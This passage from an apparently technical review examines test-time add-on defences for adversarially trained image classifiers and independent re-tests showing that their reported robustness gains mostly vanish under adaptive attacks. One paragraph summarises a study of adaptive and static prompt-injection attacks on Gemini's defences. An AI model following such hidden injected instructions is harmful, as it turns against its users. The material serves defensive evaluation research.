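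For the leading CIFAR-10 model, *c* is 93.68% and *a* is 73.71%. A detector with a 5% false positive rate has to protect about 19% of the exploitable images to make up for its false alarms, and one with a 10% rate has to protect 41%.

The verifier caught about 43% of PGD attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, but it would probably catch a smaller share on the leading robust model. If the rate did hold, robust accuracy would rise to about 78%. An ordinary classifier fails on nearly every attacked image, including many that are easy for a robust verifier. The leading robust model fails on the hard images, and a verifier trained in a similar way is likely to fail on many of them too. For feature squeezing, Cennamo and colleagues found that adversarial training usually made the detector's scores less informative, even when the attacker ignored the detector.

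## Independent re-tests of add-ons on adversarially trained models

Several add-ons have had a standard adaptive test on strong adversarially trained classifiers, but detectors still lack one. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine defences and compared each with its own base model. Five had an adversarially trained base model, and none of the five made that model more robust on CIFAR-10.

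### Re-tests before 2022

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. BPDA, EoT and related techniques defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training and remained robust when re-tested.

The six included random resizing and activation pruning. Xie and colleagues had attacked random resizing with perturbations fitted to a small set of patterns, which left a network 32.8% accurate. They called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack with EoT and reduced accuracy to 0% using perturbations of up to about 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the network mislabelled the image in all ten runs.

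The attack on activation pruning averaged the gradient over ten random prunings per step. It also had to correct for the pruning method's division by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell to 9% with perturbations of up to about 4/255, and to 0% with perturbations of up to 8/255.

Both results concern ordinary base models. Xie et al. and Dhillon et al. had also combined their methods with adversarial training, but Athalye et al. report no attack on those combinations. An accuracy of 0% means the add-on gives no protection by itself. An adversarially trained model behind the same add-on would presumably keep some robustness, but these tests don't show whether the add-on would raise or lower it.

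Athalye and colleagues tested two other defences together with adversarial training. One was PixelDefend, which uses a generative model trained on ordinary images to replace each input with a more probable image nearby. It needs training data but does not change the classifier. Its designers had reported 46% robust accuracy with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, but Athalye and colleagues measured 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

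The other was thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The classifier has to learn from encoded images, so this is not an add-on, but it shows how misleading a test of a combination can be. The designers reported 80% robust accuracy for thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the designers' attack, then got 30% with BPDA, well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. There was already a warning in the original experiments, where adversarial images made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did.

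As described earlier, Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in many of the combinations they examined in 2020. But most of those methods were part of the training process, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when someone adds a defence to a finished robust model.

### Nine defences that optimise at inference

Croce and colleagues studied nine defences that run an optimisation on every image before labelling it. Seven alter the image, and two alter the network's activations. Researchers call these adaptive test-time defences because they adjust to each input. The term is unrelated to adaptive attacks. RobustBench excludes such models because its standard attack is unreliable against them, so its leaderboard can't be used to check the results their designers report.

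All nine tests used CIFAR-10, mostly with 1,000 test images, and all but one used the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. The attacker knew the classifier's weights, the optimisation procedure and any auxiliary networks, but not the outcome of random draws. Croce and colleagues built a different attack for each defence from existing techniques such as APGD (the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack), BPDA and EoT.

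They then compared the result with the robust accuracy of the base model alone, which few designers had done using equally strong attacks. The table shows the five defences whose base model was adversarially trained.

| Add-on | Trained parts | Inference time | Reported | Re-tested | Base model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | None | 46 × | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary layer | None | 8 × | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
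| AID-purifier | A discriminator | 40 × | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao and colleagues' purifier | A contrastive network | 407 × | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| SODEF, a neural ODE defence | New final layers | 2 × | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

The other four defences used ordinary or only weakly robust base models and scored between 3.7% and 33.7% when re-tested. The highest score came from a purifier by Yoon and colleagues that adds noise to the image and then removes it with a generative model. It raised an ordinary classifier from 0% to 33.7%, but Yoon and colleagues had reported 69.71%, and the adversarially trained base models in the table do much better without any add-on.

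### How unchanged images inflate the score

For several of the reported figures, the designers ran AutoAttack on the base model and fed the resulting images to the defended version. This static attack has the weaknesses described earlier, and it is weaker still because AutoAttack returns the original image instead of its best attempt when it fails to fool the base model. It also returns the original if the base model had already mislabelled it.

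This matters little for an ordinary classifier, because AutoAttack fools it on nearly every image. But against a robust model, most of the images AutoAttack returns are clean. SODEF, for example, was built on a model called TRADES, which labels about 85% of images correctly when they are clean and 54% under attack. AutoAttack therefore changes about 31% of the images and returns the other 69% unchanged. The add-on can gain accuracy on the changed images, but the rest don't test it against an attack.

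AutoAttack discards failed adversarial images, which are the ones most likely to expose a harmful add-on. A failed image often lies close to a class boundary, on the correct side, so an add-on that shifts it slightly may push it across and cause the model to misclassify it.

Changing the transferred attack lowered SODEF's measured robust accuracy by almost nine points. Kang and colleagues designed SODEF to replace the end of the network with a neural ODE, a layer that solves a differential equation and whose stable equilibrium points are meant to absorb small perturbations. Croce and colleagues first transferred AutoAttack's default output from the base model to SODEF, which scored 60.9%, seven points above the base. They then ran APGD on the same base model and kept the highest-loss image for each input, whether or not it had fooled the model. On these images SODEF scored 52.2%, 1.7 points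 below the base. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, SODEF scored 66.8% with the first procedure and 58.2% with the second, compared with 59.1% for the base model.

Neither procedure accounted for the layer that SODEF adds. SODEF still scored slightly below its base model, and an attack that included the layer could only lower that score further. A larger version also scored below its base model. Kang and colleagues reported 71.28% robust accuracy for it, compared with 66.56% for the base model, but the re-test measured 64.20%.

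### Hedge Defense

Hedge Defense needs neither retraining nor training data. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, started from the observation that adversarial images are themselves fragile: a small further change often restores the correct label. (These are not the Wu and colleagues who designed CeTaD.) Their method looks for such a change without knowing what the correct label is. Given a received image *x′*, it searches nearby for the image that maximises the sum of the losses for all *C* classes:

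$$x_{\text{hed}} = \arg\max_{\|x'' - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_d} \; \sum_{c=1}^{C} -\log f_c(x'')$$

Here *f_c* is the probability the model gives to class *c*, and ε_d is the defender's budget, which Wu and colleagues set to 8/255, the same as the attacker's. The search starts from a random point and takes 20 steps, much like PGD. The model then labels the resulting image.

The sum is smallest when the model considers every class equally likely. For ten classes, that gives about 23. If one class has a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the sum is about 41.5. Maximising it therefore pushes the image towards a confident prediction, and the defence works if the model becomes confident in the right class. Wu and colleagues expected this because adversarial training makes the true class's score change slowly around each image, while the scores of wrong classes change more steeply.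 An attack on all classes at once should therefore mostly lower the scores of the wrong classes.

Wu and colleagues tested this idea on the TRADES model. PGD made it misclassify 2,908 of the 8,492 images it had labelled correctly. They then attacked the label the model gave each perturbed image. This second attack changed 2,889 of the 2,908 wrong labels, 1,928 of them to the correct one, but only 2,551 of the 5,584 labels that were still correct. Wrong labels do seem less stable, at least on images from an attack that was not designed to stabilise them.

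Wu and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear model in which the defence succeeds whenever the true class has the smaller gradient, as it usually does. When the wrong class has the smaller gradient, the defence moves the image in the same direction as the attack. An informed attacker can search for an image within the budget where this happens, or where the whole neighbourhood has the wrong label, and must find one to defeat the defence. Wu and colleagues point out that this is harder than finding a single misclassified image, but such images need not be rare.

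The figure of 65.70% comes from a wide network that Gowal and colleagues adversarially trained in 2020. Wu and colleagues ran nine attacks against the network without Hedge Defense, then passed the resulting images through Hedge Defense and counted an image as a failure if any of the nine attacks succeeded. Hedge Defense raised robust accuracy from 63.22% to 65.70% under all nine attacks, and from 63.24% to 70.07% under AutoAttack alone. The gains Wu and colleagues highlight in their summary, such as 66.16% to 72.66% on a larger network, were also measured under AutoAttack alone. Under all nine attacks, the larger network gained 2.46 points.

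A control experiment in the same work helps to explain the difference. Wu and colleagues replaced the optimised change with plain random noise of the same size:

| Attack on the base model | No defence | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 66.59% | 66.58% | 69.04% |
| FAB | 63.77% | 75.54% | 80.15% |
| Square Attack | 69.07% | 75.30% | 81.11% |
| AutoAttack | 63.24% | 64.80% | 70.07% |
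| Worst of nine attacks | 63.22% | 63.08% | 65.70% |

FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack stops as soon as it succeeds. Both leave the image just across the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can restore the correct classification. Adding noise therefore raises accuracy by nearly twelve points against FAB, but does not raise it against PGD or in the worst case across the nine attacks. Hedge Defense scored 0% in the worst case on an ordinary classifier, so it depends on a robust base model.

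Wu and colleagues attacked the complete system in two ways. In one, they inserted a defensive step after each step of the attack, and robust accuracy rose above 80%. They took this as evidence for the defence, but an attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore it, so an informed attack that does much worse than an uninformed one is flawed.

Their other attack ran Hedge Defense on the current image, computed the gradient at the resulting image, and applied that gradient to the current image. This is equivalent to BPDA. On a second robust model, trained by Carmon and colleagues, the attack lowered the defended system's accuracy from 66.38% to 65.78%, still 2.61 points above the base model's accuracy under PGD. The attack used only one random starting point per step, so its gradients were noisy.

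Croce and colleagues improved on this attack by using APGD with five target classes and averaging the gradient over four random starts. To save time, they ran only five steps of Hedge Defense while searching for adversarial images, then tested the images on the full 20-step version. No official code existed, so they wrote their own implementation of the defence, which scored 69.2% under a transferred AutoAttack, close to the original 70.07%.

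| Base model | Base alone | Hedge, attack ignores it | Hedge, worst of both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

The 3 to 9 point gains under the static attack disappeared in all three cases. Hedge Defense has no robustness of its own, so the base model is the best single part of the stack, and the measured combined effect Δ is −2.0, 0.0 and +0.2 points. The 2.0-point loss is 20 images out of 1,000, and a better attack on the base model might remove it. But a loss is plausible because the attacker and the defence can each move a pixel by 8/255, so the classifier may receive an image as far as 16/255 from the original, twice the distance it was trained to withstand.

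Hedge Defense's original result did not hold, and the method also needs a lot of computation, because each prediction takes 21 forward and 20 backward passes through the network. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, the larger network from the same 2020 project reached 66.15% without any add-on, 2.93 points more than the smaller one. That gain is slightly larger than the one they claimed for Hedge Defense, and running the larger network takes far less than 46 times the computation.

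### The anti-adversary layer

The anti-adversary layer also works without training or data. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, reasoned that an attack lowers the model's confidence in the correct class, so the defence should raise it again. The system doesn't know the correct class and uses the model's own prediction, ŷ(*x*), in its place. It then changes the image to make the model more confident in that prediction:

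$$g(x) = f(x + \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \arg\min_{\zeta} L\bigl(f(x+\zeta),\, \hat{y}(x)\bigr)$$

In practice, it takes two gradient steps, each of which moves every colour value by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The layer cannot make the classifier more robust. Suppose the base model labels an adversarial image of a cat "dog". The layer takes "dog" as its target and adjusts the image to raise the model's confidence in that label. If the base model labels the image "cat", the layer reinforces "cat". Either way, the label stays the same, so the decision boundary (the line in image space where the label changes) does not move. The same images fool the base model and the defended one, so the two have the same robust accuracy, as with output steps that never change the top-ranked class. Croce and colleagues found that numerical error occasionally changed labels, but this stopped when they made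 the steps smaller.

Alfarra and colleagues nevertheless measured large gains. Their defence raised the robust accuracy of AWP, their strongest adversarially trained base model, from 60.53% to 79.21% under AutoAttack. The average gain over five CIFAR-10 models was about 19 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Under FAB alone, the defended AWP model had a robust accuracy of 87.06%, slightly below its clean accuracy of 88.25%.

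These gains come from the layer interfering with the attack's search. When the model is highly confident almost everywhere, the loss is nearly flat, so small changes to the image barely change it and gradient attacks have no useful direction to follow. Square Attack does not use gradients, but it compares the scores the model returns, which also become uninformative.

Alfarra and colleagues partly conceded the point, writing that an attacker with full access can make adversarial images on the base model that will also fool the defended model. They concluded that the base model's robust accuracy is a lower bound for the defended system in the worst case. It is an upper bound under their argument, because the defended system fails wherever the base model does. They also called this "the least realistic setting", although the attacker only has to leave out the layer.

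Croce and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. Their attack, RayS, uses only the predicted label, which the layer doesn't change. With 10,000 queries per image, it reduced the accuracy of both the base model and the defended model to 66.6%. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks and reported 86.0% for both models. A result so close to clean accuracy suggests that those attacks had made little progress, perhaps because they had too few queries.

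The re-test's 66.6% is a fair comparison but not the tightest estimate. Images made with APGD on the base model lowered both versions' accuracy to 63.7%. Since the two versions give the same labels, the 60.53% that Alfarra and colleagues measured for the base model also applies to the defended one, so their headline figure is nearly 19 points too high.

### Add-ons with trained parts

Hwang and colleagues' AID-purifier uses a discriminator, a second network trained on clean and adversarial images, to estimate from the classifier's activations how likely it is that an image is adversarial. The defence modifies each input in ten steps to lower that estimate, then classifies the result.

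Their evaluation relied mostly on images made against the classifier alone. They also tried an attack that combined the classifier's loss with the discriminator's output, but it did no more damage than the attack that ignored the discriminator. Croce and colleagues ran APGD through the whole system with BPDA and obtained very different results:

| System and attack | CIFAR-10 (budget 8/255) | CIFAR-100 (budget 8/255) | SVHN (budget 12/255) |
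|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 49.3% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| With AID-purifier, attack ignores it | 56.0% | 32.3% | 62.0% |
| With AID-purifier, attack includes it | 43.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the purifier lowers the model's robustness by about five points. The discriminator gives the attacker something new to exploit, because an image that misleads it can send the purification steps in the wrong direction.

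The exception is SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the purifier raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, or to 25.0% when Croce and colleagues attacked for longer. But the base model was unusually weak for an adversarially trained one. Croce and colleagues could reach more than 40% robust accuracy and 86% clean accuracy on SVHN with standard adversarial training. Hwang and colleagues also found that the purifier improved clean accuracy by 22 points, which suggests that something went wrong in training the base model. The result could still interest someone who has a poor model and can't replace it, but anyone who can train or download a properly trained one would do better without the purifier.

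Mao and colleagues' purifier uses a network trained to recognise when two altered copies come from the same image. An attack tends to disturb the match between copies, and the defence changes the image over 40 steps to restore it. The defence also needs other images for comparison, which the released code takes from the batch being classified.

This system's robust accuracy was 67.0% on transferred AutoAttack images. When Croce and colleagues transferred the highest-loss images instead, it was 63.9%, still above the base model's 59.4%. Attacking the full system with BPDA and 16 EoT samples per step lowered it to 58.4%. With the randomness switched off, it was 56.4%, so a little of the measured robustness came from randomness rather than purification.

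This test may have put the purifier at a disadvantage. Croce and colleagues had a single GPU and used batches of 50 images, whereas Mao and colleagues had used 512. The attacker could also alter every image in the batch, including those used for comparison. But when Croce and colleagues ran a separate version that kept the comparison images out of the attacker's reach, the purifier did not improve on the base model even against transferred attacks. The one-point difference in the main test is too small to establish that the purifier does harm, but there is no sign that it helps.

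### How to test an add-on

Croce and colleagues drew recommendations from these cases, most of which follow directly from a mistake in one of the original evaluations. They recommend that evaluators transfer attacks from the base model, including those that failed against it. They also recommend comparing the defended model with its base under query-only attacks, using both a score-based attack such as Square Attack and a label-only attack such as RayS. The label-only test would have immediately exposed the weakness of the anti-adversary layer.

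Evaluators should also run a strong gradient attack through the complete defence. If the gradients are missing or vanish over many steps, they can use BPDA, but treating the defence as if it leaves the input unchanged is not always the best approximation. Against a purifier by Shi and colleagues, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the purifier's intermediate images. This steered the whole sequence towards a wrong label, and accuracy fell from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%. For random defences, evaluators should use EoT or fix the random seed.

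An attack designed for the full defence should do at least as much damage as one that ignores the defence. If the designed attack does less, as it did for Hwang and colleagues, the evaluators need a better attack before they can judge the defence.

Athalye and colleagues also recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack, rather than reporting the average accuracy under the most successful one. In the control experiment above, this stricter measure lowers Hedge Defense's robust accuracy from 69.04% under the most damaging single attack to 65.70% under all nine. Athalye and colleagues further advise attacking again whenever the designers change the defence, because attacks on the old version may miss weaknesses in the new one.

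The most effective attack differed from one defence to the next, so there is no fixed procedure for these re-tests. Each final figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The re-tests are good evidence that the reported gains were too high, but the small remaining differences between the defended models and their base models are much less certain.

### Re-tests since 2022

No later study seems to match this one in breadth. MeanSparse, described in the first section, recently followed the same pattern on RobustBench. Its gain under AutoAttack became a small loss when evaluators used BPDA. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly counts adversarial training, despite its limitations, among the defences that have withstood adaptive attacks.

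Some designers now publish tests of their own add-ons against attackers who know about the defence. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes TTC, an add-on for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its main results assume an attacker who does not know about TTC, but it also describes an attack that includes TTC in the attacker's objective. *ATAC* (2025) proposes another add-on for CLIP and tests both methods with attacks tailored to them. ATAC corrects an image only when altered copies of it shift in a consistent direction, so one of the attacks is designed to trigger a correction that produces the wrong label. Both add-ons had lower robust accuracy under the tailored attacks than under an ordinary PGD attack.

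Work on language models supports the advice to run static and adaptive attacks side by side. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares the two on eight defences against malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads. Adaptive attacks did at least as well as static ones in 16 of 24 comparisons. In the other eight, the static attacks, which were prepared on the undefended model, worked better, presumably because the defence made new attacks harder to find but did not remove the weakness.

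### Whether the approach still has promise

Croce and colleagues called their results disappointing but did not dismiss defences that optimise at inference. Such a defence can adapt to each input, whereas an adversarially trained model is fixed after training. Similar methods already help classifiers cope with natural changes such as noise or blur. Another method could still work, and the nine that failed differ enough that no single flaw explains all the failures.

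They also suggested that the extra computation could become an advantage if the attacker had to do even more of it than the defender. Athalye and colleagues had argued against this in 2018, writing that a model is no more robust if an adversarial image takes ten seconds to find instead of one. That is right for robust accuracy as defined here, which sets no limit on the attacker's effort, though an operator facing attackers with limited resources might still value the delay.

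Hedge Defense is not an encouraging example here. The defender runs all 20 steps on every image, including the harmless ones. Croce and colleagues needed only five steps per gradient to find adversarial images that worked against the full 20-step defence, and an attacker does this computation only for the images they choose to attack.

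## Newer training-free add-ons for adversarially trained models

Since the re-tests of 2022, several groups have proposed ways to strengthen an adversarially trained classifier without training it further. Some of these add-ons need far less computation than Hedge Defense, and some designers attacked their own complete systems. The gains under those attacks are mostly one or two percentage points. The much larger gains reported in this literature were measured under static attacks.

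### Attacking the received image again

If someone alters an image step by step to raise an adversarially trained classifier's confidence in "toucan", parts of the image begin to look like a toucan to a person. Researchers call this property, which ordinary classifiers lack, perceptually aligned gradients. Blau, Ganz and colleagues used it to build an add-on called TETRA (*Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, 2023).

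TETRA changes the received image *x* towards every class in turn and compares how much change each class took. For class *c*, it searches for the change δ that minimises

$$L(f(x+\delta), c) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more confident in class *c*, the second keeps the change small, and γ sets the balance between them. After 30 gradient steps per class, the system returns the class that required the smallest change, regardless of the model's original prediction. Suppose an attacker has altered a photo of a cat so that the model classifies it as a horse. The photo still looks like a cat, so turning it into a convincing cat should take less change than turning it into a convincing horse.

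The method needs no training data, but Blau and colleagues tuned the step size and γ separately for each classifier, which in practice takes some labelled images. ImageNet has too many classes for the full method, so a faster version, FETRA, considers only the 20 classes the base model ranks highest.

On a large CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues had adversarially trained, TETRA raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 65.88% to 72.02% at the usual budget. The gain was larger against L2 perturbations, which the network had not been trained on. At an L2 budget of 1.0, accuracy rose from 27.21% to 49.21%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.09% to 88.18%, and on CIFAR-100 a similar network lost more than nine points. Inference on CIFAR-10 took 23 to 127 times as long as with the base model alone.

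All these figures come from static attacks. Blau and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the base classifier, then applied TETRA to the resulting images. AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails, so about three quarters of the images in the 72.02% test probably reached TETRA unaltered. Hedge Defense also showed a gain in this kind of test, but showed none when Croce and colleagues attacked the whole system.

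Blau and colleagues designed one informed attack, but it targets only FETRA's shortcut. It tries to push the correct class out of the 20 candidates, and on ImageNet it lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. It does not target the comparison of distances, which determines the final classification. An attack on that step would look for an image within the perturbation budget that lies closer to a convincing horse than to a convincing cat. It could follow gradients through the 30 steps or approximate them with BPDA. Without results from such an attack, 72.02% is a loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

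TETRA also doesn't make a network robust by itself. When it was added to a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was about 1% under each attack, even though the attacks weren't adapted to TETRA.

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, re-attack only the images that a detector has flagged. Their method moves a flagged image in the direction that lowers the model's confidence in its current label until the label changes, then returns the new label. Many attacks stop just past a class boundary, so the nearest different label is often the one the image had before the attack. The method requires no training data and no preset strength for the re-attack.

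Morimoto and colleagues tested it on ordinary classifiers such as VGG-19, with seven attacks that did not account for the correction step. For each attack, they used 1,000 successful adversarial images from each of three datasets. The re-attack restored the correct label at least 91% of the time. The rate was lowest for LocalSearch, a query-only attack whose images can end up far from the decision boundary.

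On an adversarially trained model, the re-attack could spoil correct labels, as DAD's correction step could. It would spoil every correct label it received, because it always changes the label. The leading CIFAR-10 model labels 73.71% of attacked images correctly, so if a detector flagged every attack on it, accuracy under attack could be no higher than about 26%. To avoid this, the detector would have to flag only the attacks that had succeeded, which is harder than detecting that someone has altered the image.

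The correction may also work less often on robust models. In the Hedge Defense experiments, a second attack on the TRADES model restored the correct label for only about two thirds of the misclassified images. An attacker who knows about the second attack can also look for an image whose nearest other class is wrong too.

### Changing the last layers

Two other add-ons change how the network uses the features it has computed, without altering the image. The last layer of a typical classifier multiplies a list of features φ(*x*) by a weight vector β_*c* for each class *c*, and the class with the highest result becomes the label. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) modifies these weights once, before deployment, so it doesn't slow inference.

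The defender first runs the training images through the network and computes the covariance matrix Σ of their features. Its eigenvectors *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue λ_*i* measures how strongly ordinary images vary along direction *u_i*. Every direction then gets a score for each class:

$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i \left(\beta_c^{\top} u_i\right)^2$$

The defender keeps the *K* highest-scoring directions for each class, pools them in a matrix *Ũ*, and replaces the weights β with *ŨŨ*ᵀβ. This removes the components of β along the other directions.

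Suppose one direction has an eigenvalue of 4 and an alignment of 0.5 with the class weights, while another has an eigenvalue of 0.1 and an alignment of 0.9. Their scores are 1.0 and 0.08. The weights align more strongly with the second direction, but ordinary images hardly vary along it, so removing it barely reduces accuracy. An attacker who could push features along that direction would no longer be able to exploit it.

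Singh and colleagues justify the score with a lower bound on robustness in a simplified model, where the true label equals the model's output plus noise. For a projection *M* onto some set of directions, the bound is

$$\beta_c^{\top}\Sigma M\beta_c \;-\; L\Delta\,\|\beta_c\|\sqrt{\sigma^2+\beta_c^{\top}\Sigma\beta_c}$$

where Δ is the attacker's L2 budget, *L* limits how fast the features can change as the image changes, and σ² bounds the variance of the noise. Only the first term depends on which directions *M* keeps. If they are eigenvectors, that term is the sum of their scores, so keeping the highest scores maximises the bound.

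The attacker's budget appears only in the second term, which treats all directions alike. The score therefore selects the directions that carry the most signal. The theorem does not establish whether those directions are also the hardest to attack, so that has to be tested by experiment.

The gains in the experiments were small. Singh and colleagues ran PGD against the modified network and found improvements of 1.1 to 2.2 points on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. On a stronger model from Carmon and colleagues, they report that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.53% to 60.72% with *K* = 10. The 60.72% figure is too high, because FAB alone reduced the modified network's accuracy to 60.21% in the same test, and robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any single attack at the same budget. The gain over the measured base is therefore at most 0.68 points.

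Still, the results are consistent with a sound evaluation. The modified network is an ordinary differentiable one, so nothing obstructs the gradients. Attacks aimed directly at it also did more damage than attacks transferred from the base model. With a PGD-trained base, for example, accuracy was 43.29% under the direct attack and 46.02% under the transferred one.

The method uses the training images but not their labels. Singh and colleagues also computed the covariance from test images instead. Under transferred L∞ attacks, this changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points in either direction, so other unlabelled images of the same kind might also work.

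The defence in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) switches off neurons that do not matter to the likely class of each image. This is meant to block a shift in activations that Kulkarni and Weng found when they ran PGD on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. When an attack succeeded, the activations of the neurons most important to the true class fell by 33% on average, those of the neurons most important to the wrong label rose by about as much, and the other neurons barely changed.

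The defender starts by ranking the neurons in the second-to-last layer for every class. One way is to switch off each neuron in turn and measure how far the class's score drops on training images of that class, which takes about 28 minutes for 512 neurons. A faster way, which takes two minutes, is to compare each neuron's activity across many images with scores from the image-text model CLIP for how well those images match the class name. Both rankings used the training set, though a tenth of it was enough to produce a gain.

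The network then runs twice on each image it receives:

1. The first run adds random noise to the image, with a standard deviation of half the attacker's budget, and produces a provisional label.
2. The second run uses the image without noise, keeps only the neurons most important to the provisional label, and produces the final label.

The second run keeps 50 of the 512 or 640 neurons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 750 of 2,048 on ImageNet. Inference takes twice as long as with the base model.

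Kulkarni and Weng report improvements of up to 3.4 points under white-box attacks, 3.8 under query-only attacks and 1.5 under adaptive attacks. The average gains under AutoAttack were 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 4.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet.

Their more demanding test counts an image as broken if any of nine attacks succeeds. Three target the complete defence, and six come from the base model, including versions that keep the highest-loss image, as Croce and colleagues recommend. On this test, the gains shrink to 0.9 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 to 3.0 on CIFAR-100, and 0.6 to 0.9 on ImageNet.

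A control experiment on one CIFAR-10 model shows where the gain comes from:

| Version | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| Noise only | 56.19% | 56.14% |
| Neuron selection only | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| Both | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Without noise, an image that fools the base model also gets a wrong provisional label, so the second run keeps the wrong class's neurons and repeats the mistake. AutoAttack nevertheless shows a spurious 2.4-point gain for this version. With noise, the first run sometimes recovers the right label for an image near the boundary, and the selected neurons reinforce it.

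The remaining 1.76 points are less certain to survive a better attack. Running AutoAttack directly on the complete defence left accuracy at 59.61%, but transferring a targeted attack from the base model lowered it to 57.58%, so the direct attacks were probably too weak.

RayS, which uses only predicted labels, reduced the base model's accuracy to 61.68% but left the defended model's at 85.03%, almost its clean accuracy, probably because the random labels disrupted the search. None of the six transferred attacks included the noise, so a natural next step would be to search for images that the base model mislabels under most draws of it. In the defence's favour, the test was strict, because each of the nine attacks drew fresh noise and one unlucky draw was enough to count an image as broken.

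Kulkarni and Weng also tested three older add-ons, Hedge Defense, SODEF and the anti-adversary layer, against the nine attacks, on base models that Croce and colleagues had not used for them. The add-ons changed robust accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.50 points, which agrees with the earlier re-tests.

### Mixing in an ordinary classifier

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, pursue a different goal. They accept a small loss of robustness in order to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. Their system runs a robust classifier and an ordinary one on the same image and mixes their outputs:

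$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\, e(x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(M(r(x))\bigr)$$

Here *e*(*x*) puts all its probability on the ordinary classifier's label, and *r*(*x*) is the robust classifier's list of raw scores. *M* exaggerates differences in confidence by standardising the scores, pushing the low ones towards zero, and raising the rest to a power.

In effect, the formula outputs the ordinary classifier's label unless the robust classifier gives another class a probability that exceeds that label's by more than (1 − α)/α. On CIFAR-100, α is 0.986, so the required margin is about 1.4 percentage points.

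The switch works because robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. On a clean image that is hard for the robust model, its margin is small, so the ordinary model determines the prediction. Under attack, the ordinary model is often confidently wrong, but the robust model's margin is usually large enough to override it.

Bai and colleagues leave both networks unchanged and tune only α and the three parameters of *M*. The tuning requires labelled images and one round of attacks on the robust model. On one GPU, attacking 1,000 images took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and nearly three hours for ImageNet. Trying 512 parameter settings then took seconds. Results were almost the same with 300 images, but with 100, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 41.6% to 39.5%.

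The benefit was largest on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rose from 75.22% to 83.08% and robust accuracy fell from 42.67% to 41.80%. The ordinary classifier scored 91.38% on clean images, so the mixture recovered about half the gap in clean accuracy between the two models. The extra computation depends on the size of the ordinary network and ranged from 25% on CIFAR-10 to about 100% on ImageNet.

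These figures come from a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture. The ordinary classifier contributes only a label, which has no useful gradient, and parts of *M* are nearly flat. Bai and colleagues therefore computed gradients on a smoother copy of the system that uses the ordinary model's full probabilities and mostly bypasses *M*. Without the bypass, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97%, and the query-only Square Attack broke 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed. With the bypass, Square Attack broke no additional images, a good sign that the gradients were reliable.

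The combined effect Δ is negative by design, because the tuning for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 allows the robust model to lose its deciding margin on 1.5% of the attacked images it would otherwise get right. On CIFAR-100, the mixture still gives more correct answers overall unless more than about 90% of inputs are attacks. On CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy rises by 1.92 points and robust accuracy falls by 1.36, the break-even point is about 59%. Both thresholds would be far lower for an operator who considers a successful attack much worse than an ordinary mistake.

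### Purification with a diffusion model

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the purifier described earlier. DiffPure first mixes the received image *x′* with random noise *z*:

$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{a}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a}\,z$$

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more noise. A pre-trained diffusion model then gradually removes the noise, and the classifier labels the result. Too little noise lets the perturbation through, and too much can change what the picture shows.

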